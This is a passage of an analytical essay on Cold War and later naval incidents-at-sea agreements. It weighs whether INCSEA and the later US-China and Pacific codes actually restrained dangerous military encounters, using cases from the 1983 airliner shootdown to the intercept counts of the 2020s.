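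M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against postponing the review by 90 days. He warned that the Soviets could then claim that the agreement had been breached and had to be renegotiated. He also pointed out that the review existed so that each navy could seek redress for violations, and the Americans now had some to raise. The second argument seems stronger, because a 90-day delay would still have left time for a meeting in 1980 but would have spared the Soviet admirals from answering for the Harlan County incident while the evidence was fresh. Cifrino won, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow to discuss the case. Winkler doesn't record what the Soviets replied.

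The Americans went ahead with the review but cut back the entertainment. They declined lavish outings beyond the capital, and the two sides had only a dinner and a return reception. The Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Reagan administration kept to this "saltines and seltzer" format. The visiting Soviets had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they were taken to the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in the Virginia suburbs. Winkler nevertheless calls the talks of 1981, 1982 and 1983 cordial.

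On 1 September 1983 the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a civilian airliner, west of Sakhalin. The Soviet Navy then tried to obstruct the American and Japanese ships that went to the area for recovery operations. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The United States protested through the channel INCSEA provides. Foley, by now the commander of the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and said the Soviets did. Three years earlier, he had been ready to postpone the review. Kurth said the Soviets discussed their conduct openly at the 1984 review and did everything they could to restore confidence.

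In 1985, politicians did interrupt the process. That March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany killed Major Arthur Nicholson, an American army officer. The Soviets neither apologised nor compensated his family, and the Pentagon responded by cutting the social and informal sessions from that summer's naval review in Washington. The Soviets then cancelled the review without a formal explanation, according to *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea* (1985), a wire report in the Los Angeles Times. A State Department spokesman said both sides still considered the talks important and would look for another date.

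*Weinberger Scuttles Sense* (1985), an opinion piece also in the Los Angeles Times, blamed US Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger for the change of programme. It credited the reviews with "a major reduction in near collisions and other incidents", again without figures.

The navies probably held the cancelled 1985 meeting later. Winkler writes that they continued to meet every year, and the navies called the 2012 session the fortieth, which fits an unbroken series from 1973. By that count the cancelled session should have been the thirteenth, but the wire report calls it the fourteenth. The quarrel over Nicholson lasted much longer, and the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, expressed regret only in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*.

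These years count against the simple version of the détente explanation. The reviews continued after the invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of the airliner, and in 1985, with relations still poor, Lehman put the frequency of incidents well below its level before the agreement. It is harder to say how much of that difference was due to the agreement itself. These accounts include no yearly counts for 1979 to 1985, so harassment could have doubled since the mid-1970s and still looked low beside the 1960s. The Harlan County case and the obstruction after the airliner was shot down also suggest that politics could still bring harassment back. The agreement did not prevent the harassment in 1983, though it helped to end it.

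### Why officers might have kept to it

The two navies held back partly because each could harass the other's surveillance forces. Edward Marolda, a US Navy historian, says the agreement came from a "cold-eyed assessment" that an unexpected incident between heavily armed ships could lead to a world war. But the two navies were just as exposed in 1970, when incidents were rising. Exposure gave them a motive for restraint, but a defender of INCSEA can argue that neither could act on it without agreed procedures.

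The two governments had motives besides safety. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, uses American records of the negotiations to argue that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". Defenders could accept most of this, because they never claimed that INCSEA ended the confrontation, and the negotiators wanted a form of it with fewer collisions.

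Privacy helped too. Before the first review in May 1973, Vice Admiral John Weinel told the American delegation not to posture, not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. He said both navies could see "the foolishness of the games of chicken". The airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, though he never understood why he said so. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. The exchange would probably have gone less well in front of reporters.

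In *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler treats the annual review and the use of naval attachés instead of diplomats as essential to the agreement's survival. But the navies never ran the process entirely on their own. A file list from the Ronald Reagan Library includes a memo to Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, about the "navy to navy" talks, and Weinberger's instructions in 1982 even forbade the delegation to travel overnight outside Moscow.

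The Japan Institute of International Affairs says the agreement "relied on the self-control of ship commanders". A captain has more reason for self-control if his own admirals, who decide whether he gets another ship, will have to answer for him at the next review. Soviet naval leaders, who already worried about inexperienced captains, gained a written standard they could enforce without seeming to give in to the Americans. Such accountability works best on captains who misbehave on their own initiative. If the Soviet Navy could call off the harassment after the airliner shootdown as promptly as Foley suggests, senior officers had probably ordered or at least allowed it, and captains' self-control had little to do with how it started.

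Each navy also had something to lose if the other stopped cooperating. In Lehman's account, the Soviets conceded by dropping certain kinds of harassment, and the Americans by changing their bomber intercepts, which had been the main Soviet grievance in the 1971 talks. Cifrino feared that the Soviets would respond to an American delay by using it as an excuse to reopen the whole agreement. Something similar happened on a small scale in 1985, when the Americans withdrew the hospitality and the Soviets withdrew their delegation.

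Finally, the Soviet Navy gained standing from the arrangement. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of several American delegations, recalled that his side saw INCSEA as a technical agreement, while the Soviet Navy saw it as something that set it apart from the other Soviet services. When Weinel landed in Moscow for the 1974 review, his hosts timed the arrival of his luggage. It appeared in about four minutes, and Alekseyev proudly told him to collect it. The hosts evidently cared how they looked to their guests, which would also explain why cutting the dinners caused so much offence. Glantz's figures suggest that the Soviet Navy's prestige at home peaked in the 1970s, since its strategists' closed journal carried almost nothing on naval strategy in the early 1980s. As the navy lost prestige at home, its admirals may have valued the American connection more, which would fit the conciliatory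 mood Kurth found in 1984.

Almost all of this evidence about Soviet motives comes from Americans. Jared McKinney, who reviewed Winkler's book, praises its fairness but complains that it uses virtually no Russian sources. He asks whether Soviet officers agreed that the Americans were nearly always in the right or believed the reverse. If they believed the reverse, Soviet records from these years may contain their own list of American practices that did or did not stop.

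### The allies follow

Other NATO governments eventually wanted the same terms. The European Leadership Network gives dates for ten of the twelve members' agreements. Turkey signed with Russia, and the others with the Soviet Union.

| Year signed | NATO state |
|---|---|
| 1972 | United States |
| 1986 | United Kingdom |
| 1988 | West Germany |
| 1989 | France, Italy, Norway |
| 1990 | Spain, Netherlands |
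| 1991 | Canada |
| 2004 | Turkey (in force 2008) |
| Not given | Greece, Portugal |

These governments had watched the American agreement at work for years before they copied it, so their decision to do so is a modest endorsement. But none of the allied agreements with known dates came before 1986, and most came as the Cold War was ending, when promising to behave well towards the Soviet fleet required them to give up little. Britain did not sign one until almost 16 years after its carrier Ark Royal collided with a Soviet destroyer in 1970.

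## The case that such rules only work where both sides already want calm

The allies signed most of their agreements with Moscow when good behaviour required little sacrifice. Sceptics think all such rules follow this pattern. In their view, two navies will sign a code and keep to it if both want to avoid trouble, and otherwise will refuse to sign, or sign and carry on as before.

Pedrozo makes this case most fully in his 2012 article. He is a retired US Navy captain who worked in the Pentagon while it negotiated a 1998 agreement with China on maritime consultations, and he later advised on investigations under that agreement. He thinks INCSEA worked well between the Americans and the Soviets but opposes copying it for China.

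### Unequal navies and a Cold War name

One of Pedrozo's objections is that an INCSEA would treat the Chinese and American navies as equals. The Soviet fleet of the early 1970s had the world's largest submarine force and 25 cruisers to America's nine. By his count, China in 2012 had 75 surface combatants to America's 102, and no aircraft carriers to America's 11. He also argues that an agreement might help the Chinese navy win a larger share of China's defence budget, of which it already received more than a third.

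The figures are out of date, since China has now commissioned three carriers and has more warships than the United States. The argument was weak even in 2012, because a collision can cause a crisis whatever the size of the fleets. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about seventy miles off Hainan island. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and China held the American crew for eleven days. Prestige can also help an agreement last, as it may have with the Soviet Navy.

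Pedrozo also objects that INCSEA was an agreement between adversaries, and that offering one to China would label it an adversary too. Admiral Gary Roughead, then Chief of Naval Operations, made the same point to the Financial Times in January 2011, saying that asking for such an agreement "almost defines the type of relationship".

According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the American delegation kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title of the 1998 agreement with China because of its Cold War connotations, but the text adopted many of INCSEA's provisions. Relations have since soured despite the agreement. Binnendijk, writing for the Atlantic Council, recommended that the Biden administration negotiate an incidents-at-sea agreement with China, partly because relations were much worse than in 2001, when U.S. and Chinese military aircraft collided, and a similar collision could escalate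 further.

### Rules that already exist

Roughead mainly argued that the two navies already had an agreement: "It is called the rules of the road." He meant the COLREGs, and thought them adequate for safe contact with any navy. In 2014 James Holmes, in *The Limits of Pacific Maritime Law*, wrote that INCSEA and similar pacts "largely duplicate existing rules" and are essentially diplomatic promises not to provoke rivals. He thought them worth having where sailors would comply. But he recalled a dhow in the Persian Gulf that passed about fifty yards ahead of a 58,000-ton battleship in a narrow channel. A skipper who ignored the existing rules like that would probably ignore a new code too.

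Much of INCSEA repeats the COLREGs, but it adds a ban on mock attacks, rules for pilots and an annual review. The rules of the road alone had not prevented the Walker collisions.

Pedrozo replies that by 2012 other instruments had filled these gaps, including a draft code among Pacific navies that discouraged mock attacks and dangerous use of lasers. Doshi (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, disagrees and considers the American arrangements with China less binding, detailed, operational and effective than INCSEA.

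Pedrozo concedes that an INCSEA could help calm an encounter with China, but argues that China breaks the rules it has already accepted and would ignore new ones too. He cites Chinese research in Japanese waters without the notice that a 2001 agreement required. He also cites warning shots at Filipino fishing boats in February 2011 and the cutting of a Vietnamese survey ship's cable that May, both after China signed a 2002 declaration promising restraint in the South China Sea.

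Most of these cases are disputes over who owns an island or the oil under the seabed, which INCSEA would not have covered. Pedrozo's evidence on flying is more relevant and more favourable to China. He writes that Chinese pilots kept intercepting American reconnaissance aircraft after 2001 but did so much more safely and professionally. The Chinese military could evidently change its habits, but it did so without an INCSEA and soon after losing a pilot, which is what a sceptic of such agreements would expect.

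### Fishing boats and coast guards

By Pedrozo's account, most Chinese harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009 came from civilian agencies responsible for ocean surveys and fisheries, and from 2009 China also used merchant ships and trawlers. On 8 March 2009, a Chinese navy intelligence ship, two civilian agency vessels and two cargo ships surrounded USNS Impeccable, an American surveillance ship. The cargo ships tried to snag the cable of Impeccable's towed sonar, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency stop. The navy ship did not take part directly. Two months later, Chinese fishing boats came within ninety feet of USNS Victorious, whose unarmed crew turned a water hose on them.

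A navy-to-navy agreement would not have bound any of the harassing ships, and neither would a copy of INCSEA's 1973 protocol, which protects civilian ships but does not restrain them.

Bowers (2018), in *Escalation at Sea*, suggests separate agreements for coast guards. He compares Asia's fast-growing coast guards with the Soviet Navy around 1970, whose commanders worried about their inexperienced officers. Such agreements could work for uniformed government crews, but it is much harder to see how they would work for fishing boats. Governments find fishing boats useful for harassment because they can deny having sent them, and a government that wants to keep this option has little reason to give it up in an agreement. Pedrozo thinks the American videos show clearly that officials direct the boats, but China would not have to accept this at a review meeting.

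### The Black Sea collision of 1988

INCSEA regulates how a surveillance ship behaves, which is of little use when the other government says the ship has no right to be there. The United States and China have this dispute. China claims it may forbid foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters out to 200 nautical miles where it has economic rights. The United States says navies keep the freedom of the high seas there. Pedrozo expects China would use INCSEA talks to demand that American surveillance stay a minimum distance from its coast, and would then try to end it altogether.

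He argues that INCSEA worked because the Americans and Soviets mostly agreed about the law of the sea. But for the agreement's first 17 years they disagreed about whether warships could enter territorial waters without permission. Soviet rules of 1983 allowed foreign warships innocent passage only along certain routes, none of them in the Black Sea. The United States rejected these limits and sent warships through Soviet waters to assert its right of passage. *Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves 1993) explains that American officials feared the right would lapse if they never used it.

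The Soviet response grew rougher over time. In August 1979 Soviet aircraft made more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea. In February 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of another American destroyer. In March 1986 the cruiser Yorktown and the destroyer Caron spent about two hours in Soviet waters off Crimea, and the head of the Soviet Navy suggested afterwards that his forces might have attacked if the ships had stayed longer.

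The same two ships returned on 12 February 1988. A Soviet frigate warned Caron by radio that Soviet ships had orders to stop the violation and that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". Caron replied that it was engaged in innocent passage. About 15 minutes later, one Soviet frigate scraped Caron's side, and another turned into Yorktown, damaging two missile canisters and losing its own anchor. Both American ships held their course and left Soviet waters within two hours.

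Caron reported an INCSEA violation, although the agreement does not apply in territorial waters. Even if it had applied, it would probably have made little difference. A shared signal code can prevent a misunderstanding, but the Soviets called on the right channel and said plainly what they would do, and the Americans understood them. The CIA judged that the Soviet order had probably come from the highest political level.

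The two governments then held two sets of talks. Officers drafted the DMA Agreement, which did not address rights of passage. Specialists in the law of the sea discussed passage and found that the two governments were relying on different versions of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The English version lets a coastal state restrict ships to sea lanes where the safety of navigation makes this necessary. The Russian version mentions necessity and safety separately, so Soviet lawyers could argue that security was reason enough.

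On 23 September 1989, foreign ministers James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze signed a joint interpretation at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. It gave all warships the right of innocent passage without notice or permission, even where a coastal state had designated no sea lanes. Moscow gave up its contrary legal claim and changed its regulations to match. In return, the United States assured Moscow that it had no reason or intention to send more ships through Soviet territorial waters to assert the right. Aceves found no further American incursions into those waters in the Black Sea.

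The sceptics are right that a legal bargain ended this dispute, not a procedure. SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) distinguishes serious disputes over law and boundaries, which need the most senior leaders, from other kinds of risk, which call for different treatment. INCSEA had kept working on the high seas for years while the question of territorial waters stayed open. This is only limited reassurance about China, because the Soviet dispute was about a strip 12 nautical miles wide, while the Chinese one covers most of the waters where American and Chinese forces meet.

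The 1989 text also includes some rules of conduct. A coastal state that doubts whether a ship's passage is innocent must tell the ship why and give it a chance to explain or correct what it is doing. Both crews were fairly restrained during the collision. Soviet officers said later that they had no thought of using weapons and that American sailors had smiled, waved and taken pictures. Sixteen years of INCSEA may have helped them stay calm, though nobody has shown that it did.

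### Risk as a bargaining tool

The State Department believed the Soviets began to negotiate seriously about passage only after the 1988 collision. If so, the United States got the legal result it wanted by sending ships where they might be rammed.

The economist Thomas Schelling called this kind of pressure "the threat that leaves something to chance". Nobody would believe a government that threatened to start a nuclear war over a naval patrol. But a government can do something that makes an unwanted war slightly more likely, and keep doing it until the other side gives way. McDermott describes this as a way for nuclear powers to compete by manipulating the risk of disaster.

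Suppose a coastal state values an end to foreign patrols at 100 units. It thinks that flying dangerously close to them raises its chance of getting this by ten percentage points, an expected gain of 10. The close passes also add a one in 10,000 chance of a war in which it would lose 50,000 units, an expected loss of 5. Harassing the patrols therefore gives it a net expected gain of 5, which it would give up under a rule that kept its pilots at a safe distance. The patrolling state would benefit from the same rule, because it would face less danger and less pressure to leave.

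Washington and Beijing may want different things from a code. Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, finds that they have "asymmetric interests in risk reduction", with Washington seeking safer encounters. The Diplomat's *The US-China MOU on Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014) likewise argues that Chinese intercepts are deliberate messages and seldom "unplanned", so a code for accidental meetings will not prevent them.

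However, harassment only works as pressure if the other side knows what would make it stop. A young captain who comes too close on his own initiative adds danger without gaining his government anything, so even a government that harasses on purpose has reason to want rules against unauthorized approaches.

Rivals also have more reason to accept rules when each can harass the other, as the Americans and Soviets could by the late 1960s. In 2012, China had few ships exposed to such harassment. But Pedrozo himself says China may change its view of military activities in the EEZ as its navy operates farther from home, as the Soviets changed theirs on innocent passage.

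### Whether safety invites more contact

Economists use the term *moral hazard* for the tendency to take more risks when something protects you from the consequences. Rules of conduct may have this effect by making encounters safer and therefore more frequent. If a code halves the danger of each intercept but the number of intercepts doubles, the total danger is unchanged. For a coastal state that wants the patrols to stop, this is worse than having no code, because it now faces twice as many patrols and can do less to discourage them.

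The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) makes part of this argument. It says new rules may make encounters safer but predicts more incidents as long as the United States keeps operating off China's coast. Kang's *The Failing Naval Deterrence* goes further and argues that the lower risk of escalation at sea makes deterrence there more fragile and war in East Asia more likely.

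The moral hazard argument assumes that danger keeps patrols away, but there is little evidence that it does. After the EP-3 collision, the United States resumed surveillance flights off China within weeks, according to a May 2001 CNN report that Pedrozo cites. The Americans and Soviets also kept shadowing each other throughout the 1960s, even though people were dying. If a fatal collision barely interrupted the flights, safer intercepts are unlikely to lead to many more of them. Moral hazard seems more plausible for individual crews, who may come closer if they trust the other side not to shoot.

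### The India-China border in 2020

The border between India and China is a harsher test of such rules. The two countries have never agreed on the location of the Line of Actual Control, their de facto border in the Himalayas. Under a 1996 agreement, neither side may open fire or set off explosives within two kilometres of the line. In 2013 they also agreed not to follow each other's patrols in areas where they disagreed about the line's position.

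On the night of 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley with stones and clubs, some studded with nails. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four Chinese deaths. These were the first deaths in a clash on the border in 45 years.

The agreements failed to keep the armies apart. They did not settle where the line ran, so each army could regard its own patrols as lawful and the other's as intrusions. The rule against shooting may even have made the soldiers more willing to fight by hand, since they did not expect gunfire, which would be the same kind of moral hazard that affects crews.

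But nobody fired. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said that the Indian soldiers were carrying weapons and had not used them because of long-standing practice under the border agreements. If the two sides had used rifles and then artillery, the death toll could have been far higher. The agreements don't fully explain the restraint, because both governments also had good reasons to avoid a war between nuclear powers. Still, soldiers in a brawl in the dark are unlikely to have been thinking about nuclear strategy. A habit of not shooting, backed by a written rule, is probably at least part of the reason they held their fire.

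The case also suggests a limit to Schelling's argument. Both armies used patrols and scuffles to press their claims, but had agreed to rule out gunfire. A government can use small risks as leverage and still want to keep them from growing. The rule on gunfire was also much clearer than the one on patrols, since everyone present can hear a shot. It did not hold perfectly, and that September each side accused the other of firing warning shots.

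### How often incidents at sea escalate

Finally, INCSEA may have guarded against escalation that was unlikely anyway. Bowers argues that clashes are normal in contested waters but sustained escalation is unlikely. He counts 422 acts between American and Soviet forces from 1950 to 1984 that at least one side did not consider peaceful. None led to war. South Korea recorded 510 North Korean provocations at sea between 1954 and 2010, including twenty naval engagements, and none of these led to war either. Even the sinking of the South Korean corvette Cheonan in 2010, which killed 46 sailors, did not set off a wider fight.

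Bowers gives several reasons why clashes at sea may not escalate. A ship can withdraw without giving up territory, and few people ashore feel the effects of a clash. Sea battles also tend to end before help arrives. Three fights between the Koreas lasted about 14, 30 and 8 minutes. Establishing who was responsible can also take time. Investigators needed almost two months to officially attribute the Cheonan's sinking to a North Korean torpedo, which gave tempers time to cool.

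This finding weakens both the case for INCSEA and Schelling's argument. A contributor to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* points out that Schelling's theory assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If naval incidents rarely escalate, a government that harasses patrols is mostly bluffing and gives up little by stopping.

The record is also too short to show that the danger was small. If something has never happened in n trials, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible chance per trial at 3/n. For 422 incidents without a war, that is about 0.7 per cent per incident, so at Bowers's average of twelve incidents a year, the chance of war could have been as high as 8 per cent a year. The true figure was probably far lower, but the count alone is not enough to show that. Twelve of the 35 years also came after INCSEA, so the agreement may have contributed to the good record.

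Bowers calls INCSEA an effective "release valve", though he thinks an agreement is useful only if both sides see a benefit in it. He also warns that the Cold War may be a poor guide to East Asia. American and Soviet leaders knew that a clash at sea could spread to Europe and end in nuclear war. The United States and China have no armies facing each other on land, so their commanders may feel freer to escalate. Caverley and Dombrowski, who are more worried than Bowers, think the mainstream view of crises in maritime Asia is too optimistic because it leaves out operational culture, bureaucratic incentives and the temptation to strike first.

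## The same kind of rules with China, and with Russia since 2014

Since 1998 the United States has signed several agreements with China that borrow from INCSEA. INCSEA itself survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If agreed rules restrain crews, dangerous encounters with China should have become rarer as the two countries agreed more rules, and Russian crews should have kept to INCSEA after relations collapsed. If such rules only record a restraint that both sides already want, crews' behaviour should have changed with political relations, whatever their governments had signed.

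### Five texts after INCSEA

The oldest of the agreements with China sets up regular talks but contains no rules of conduct. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, usually known as the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), dates from 19 January 1998. It provides for an annual meeting of two or three days led by an admiral or general, working groups of experts, and special meetings if both sides want them. The agreement lists communication between ships that meet only as a suggested agenda item. Both sides must agree on the agenda, so either can keep a subject off it. A side that cannot attend a meeting need only send written notice, and either side can leave the agreement with three months' notice.

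Writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in December 2023, Winkler traces several MMCA provisions to INCSEA, all about meetings: they are annual, the hosts alternate, and the details stay private. He also points out that the drafters left out the signal table. In effect, they copied INCSEA's yearly review but not the rules being reviewed.

It is debatable whether the MMCA is binding. The U.S. Department of State's *Maritime matters, military safety* (1998) appeared in the official American series of treaties and other international acts, while Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese site on the South China Sea, describes the arrangement as non-binding. The answer makes little practical difference, because the only real duty is to talk and the text allows several ways to avoid it.

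The signals came from a wider group of Pacific navies, which considered a multilateral INCSEA in 1994 and gave up on it, but kept the idea of a common signal code. A working group produced a first version in 2000. China opposed early drafts because they hinted at legal status. On 22 April 2014, the navies of 21 countries adopted the Western Pacific Naval Symposium's *Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea* (2014), or CUES, at a meeting the Chinese navy hosted in Qingdao. Its opening clauses describe it as a "coordinated means of communication" with no legal force. It includes coloured flare signals and a list of English phrases, and crews are meant to keep a safe distance and generally avoid mock attacks. Saradzhyan notes in *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (2020) that CUES does not apply to coast guards.

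China narrowed CUES further on the day it was adopted. Rajagopalan (2014) reported for Reuters that Vice Admiral Xu Hongmeng said the code would not influence conduct in the disputed waters of the East and South China Seas. Chinese ships meet rivals' ships most often in those waters.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2014) was the first bilateral U.S.-Chinese text with rules of conduct. The two defence ministries signed it on 10 November 2014. (Winkler gives 14 November, two days after the presidents announced it.) According to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, China had long refused any such agreement because it implied a hostile relationship like the Soviet-American one. Roughead had raised the same objection from the American side. By 2014 both governments had apparently accepted that they would not settle their legal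 dispute and that an accident could still do them a lot of damage.

The memorandum's rules for ships repeat INCSEA's ban on mock attacks and extend it to fire-control radars, which guide weapons to a target. It also has the two sides assess incidents every year at the MMCA meetings, so those meetings finally had cases to discuss. But Valencia wrote in The Diplomat in 2014 that the memorandum is not binding, that either side can discontinue it, and that it is "without prejudice" to either side's policy on military activity in the exclusive economic zone (EEZ). China could therefore sign it and still claim that American surveillance ships had no right to be in its EEZ.

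Rules for aircraft took another ten months. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2015) records that the ministries signed them in Beijing and Washington on 15 and 18 September 2015. A pilot who intercepts another aircraft should keep a safe separation, though the annex sets no distance, and the intercepted pilot should avoid reckless manoeuvres. The annex lists things a prudent pilot avoids, such as closing at an uncontrolled speed or interfering with aircraft that are taking off from a ship.

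This annex has the most hedges. Pilots are to follow existing aviation rules and CUES "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", as quoted in The Diplomat. They should communicate but are not obliged to. Each side should not interfere with the other's activities in a declared danger area, but the same sentence states that military ships and aircraft always enjoy freedom of navigation and overflight, so neither side gives up its original position.

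Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, welcomed the annex but thought that, under the mission exception, an American bomber flying through China's air defence zone to demonstrate freedom of overflight, for example, would probably not answer a Chinese interceptor. Glaser also noted that the annex has no provision for emergency landings, 14 years after the damaged EP-3 had to land on Hainan. The 1989 DMA Agreement between the Americans and Soviets had included a procedure for crews in distress.

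Southeast Asia's defence ministers then adopted much of the American-Chinese wording. The *2018 Guidelines for Air Military Encounters*, from the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), has nearly the same list for prudent pilots and the same advice against uncivil language. The guidelines are voluntary and cover only "unintentional encounters" over the high seas, yet one annex advises pilots who intentionally approach another aircraft to identify or escort it. The drafters probably took that part from the 2015 text without adjusting the scope. Other countries' forces may use the guidelines, and BloombergQuint's *U.S., China Agree to Asia Defense Rules to Avoid Air Crashes* reports that the United States and China backed them.

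| Text | Who it covers | Where it applies | Binding? | Main hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCSEA, 1972 | US and Russian warships, auxiliaries and military aircraft | Beyond territorial waters | Yes | No fixed distances |
| MMCA, 1998 | The US and Chinese defence ministries | Talks about activities at sea | Only a duty to consult | Agenda by consensus; attendance depends on funds |
| CUES, 2014 | Ships and aircraft of 21 countries' navies | Unplanned encounters at sea | No | "Generally avoid"; China excludes disputed waters |
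| US-China memorandum, 2014 | The two countries' naval vessels | Encounters between ships | No | "Without prejudice" to policy on the EEZ |
| Air annex, 2015 | The two countries' military aircraft | Encounters in the air | No | "To the extent practicable"; mission exception; no duty to communicate |
| ASEAN guidelines, 2018 | ASEAN members' military aircraft, crewed or not; open to others | Unintentional encounters over the high seas | No | "As necessary"; each side consults its own rules on separation |

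### Whether weak rules do harm

Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*, argue that the air annex is worse than having no annex. Military aircraft already have a legal duty to fly with due regard for the safety of others, and the binding 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation reflects that duty. Under the annex, pilots "should" act consistently with the convention, but Kraska and Pedrozo wanted "shall". They fear that a government whose pilot has flown dangerously will now cite the weaker wording.

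They object to two other clauses in particular. One lets each side judge safe separation by its own national rules, although they consider China's rules incompatible with its treaty obligations. The other gives advice to intercepted pilots. After the 2001 collision, China claimed that the EP-3, a large and slow aircraft, had deliberately turned into the fighter. The annex tells both crews what to avoid, which would make a similar claim sound more reasonable next time.

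The second objection has some force, although it is sensible for a slow aircraft to hold steady when a fighter is alongside. The general argument about dilution is weaker. A non-binding text cannot cancel a treaty duty, and Kraska and Pedrozo themselves say that existing law already obliges military aircraft to follow civilian rules only "to the extent practicable". The annex adds the exception for missions. Kraska and Pedrozo also insist that China knows its legal obligations and chooses to ignore them. If they are right, writing "shall" would not have kept any Chinese fighter further away, and Washington gave up mostly a debating point by signing.

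### Intercepts before and after the rules

The two best-known incidents happened before the United States and China had agreed on any rules of conduct. The EP-3 collision came three years after the two sides signed the MMCA, and the blocking of USNS Impeccable came eleven years after. These incidents show that the MMCA's promise of annual meetings did little by itself. Glaser calls the MMCA "essentially moribund" until Xi Jinping came to power in late 2012.

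In December 2013 the cruiser USS Cowpens had to maneuver to avoid hitting a warship accompanying China's first aircraft carrier. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter flew above, below and in front of an American P-8 patrol aircraft east of Hainan and rolled to show its weapons. Glaser says the fighter came within 30 feet, while Kraska and Pedrozo say 50 feet. Glaser counts at least five unsafe intercepts that year.

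Things then improved for a while. American and Chinese ships practised CUES together in the Gulf of Aden in December 2014, and USS Fort Worth used the code when it met several Chinese warships in 2015. Glaser reported in September 2015 that unsafe intercepts had become less frequent over the past year. In the latest, on 15 September, a fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance aircraft. The air annex received its first signature the same day. Unsafe intercepts had therefore begun to decline before there were any air rules. Chinese pilots had also become more careful after 2001 without an agreement.

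The improvement did not last. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 coercive or risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years since autumn 2021, more than in the whole of the previous decade. Including intercepts of allied and partner aircraft, the total was nearly 300. For American aircraft, the figures imply that the annual rate rose about fivefold or more, from an average of at most about 18 to over 90, while CUES, the 2014 memorandum and the air annex were all in place.

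The Pentagon chose what to count, and its category includes releases of flares and chaff (strips of metal that confuse radar) as well as close passes. It also publicised the figures to put pressure on China. More American flights would have led to more intercepts too, but flights would have had to increase about fivefold to explain the whole rise. Even allowing for all this, the rules did not prevent a large increase.

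The review process had also stopped for much of that period. The MMCA's annual session met by video on 14–16 December 2021, according to the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021). China called off the MMCA meetings and other military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. The review cannot fairly be judged by its results during a boycott, but the Pentagon's count begins in autumn 2021, when the meetings were still taking place. Because the count is a single two-year total, it cannot show whether the intercepts became more frequent after the meetings stopped.

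Xi agreed to reopen military channels when he met President Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. The MMCA working group met in Honolulu in April 2024, its first session since December 2021, according to VOV World, the Vietnamese state broadcaster. American defence officials reported that risky intercepts of their aircraft had fallen since the summit. If they were right about the timing, the fall began months before the working group met, without any change to the rules.

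The most likely explanation is that Beijing told its commanders to ease off. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, said of Chinese crews in 2023 that he believed "they've been directed to be more aggressive". If pilots were flying close because of orders, they could also be ordered to stop, as the Soviet Navy apparently was after the Korean airliner was shot down in 1983.

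The meetings have since become more regular. In November 2024 China refused a meeting of defence ministers over American arms sales to Taiwan, but the MMCA session went ahead, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông. A dispute over Taiwan had stopped the talks two years earlier. In November 2025 the two militaries spent three days in Hawaii reviewing "typical cases" and how well each side had carried out the rules, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). They met there again on 28–29 May 2026 and agreed that communication helps front-line troops behave more professionally, according to CGTN (2026).

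CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, and both reports relay the Chinese military's account. Each time, China also repeated its opposition to "close-in reconnaissance". The details of MMCA talks are private, so an outsider cannot tell whether either side admitted to anything. INCSEA reviews are also private, but several retired American officers have described what happened in them.

### Japan and the Philippines

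Japan and the Philippines both adopted CUES, but China has not shown their forces the same restraint. In June 2025 Japan's defence ministry reported that a Chinese carrier fighter had come within about 45 metres of a Japanese patrol aircraft over the Pacific. That December the ministry accused fighters from the carrier Liaoning of directing their radar at Japanese fighters near Okinawa. China said its use of radar was normal in flight training. The American-Chinese memorandum discourages ships from aiming fire-control radar at each other, but Japan is not a party to it, and Japan and China also disagreed about what the radar had been doing.

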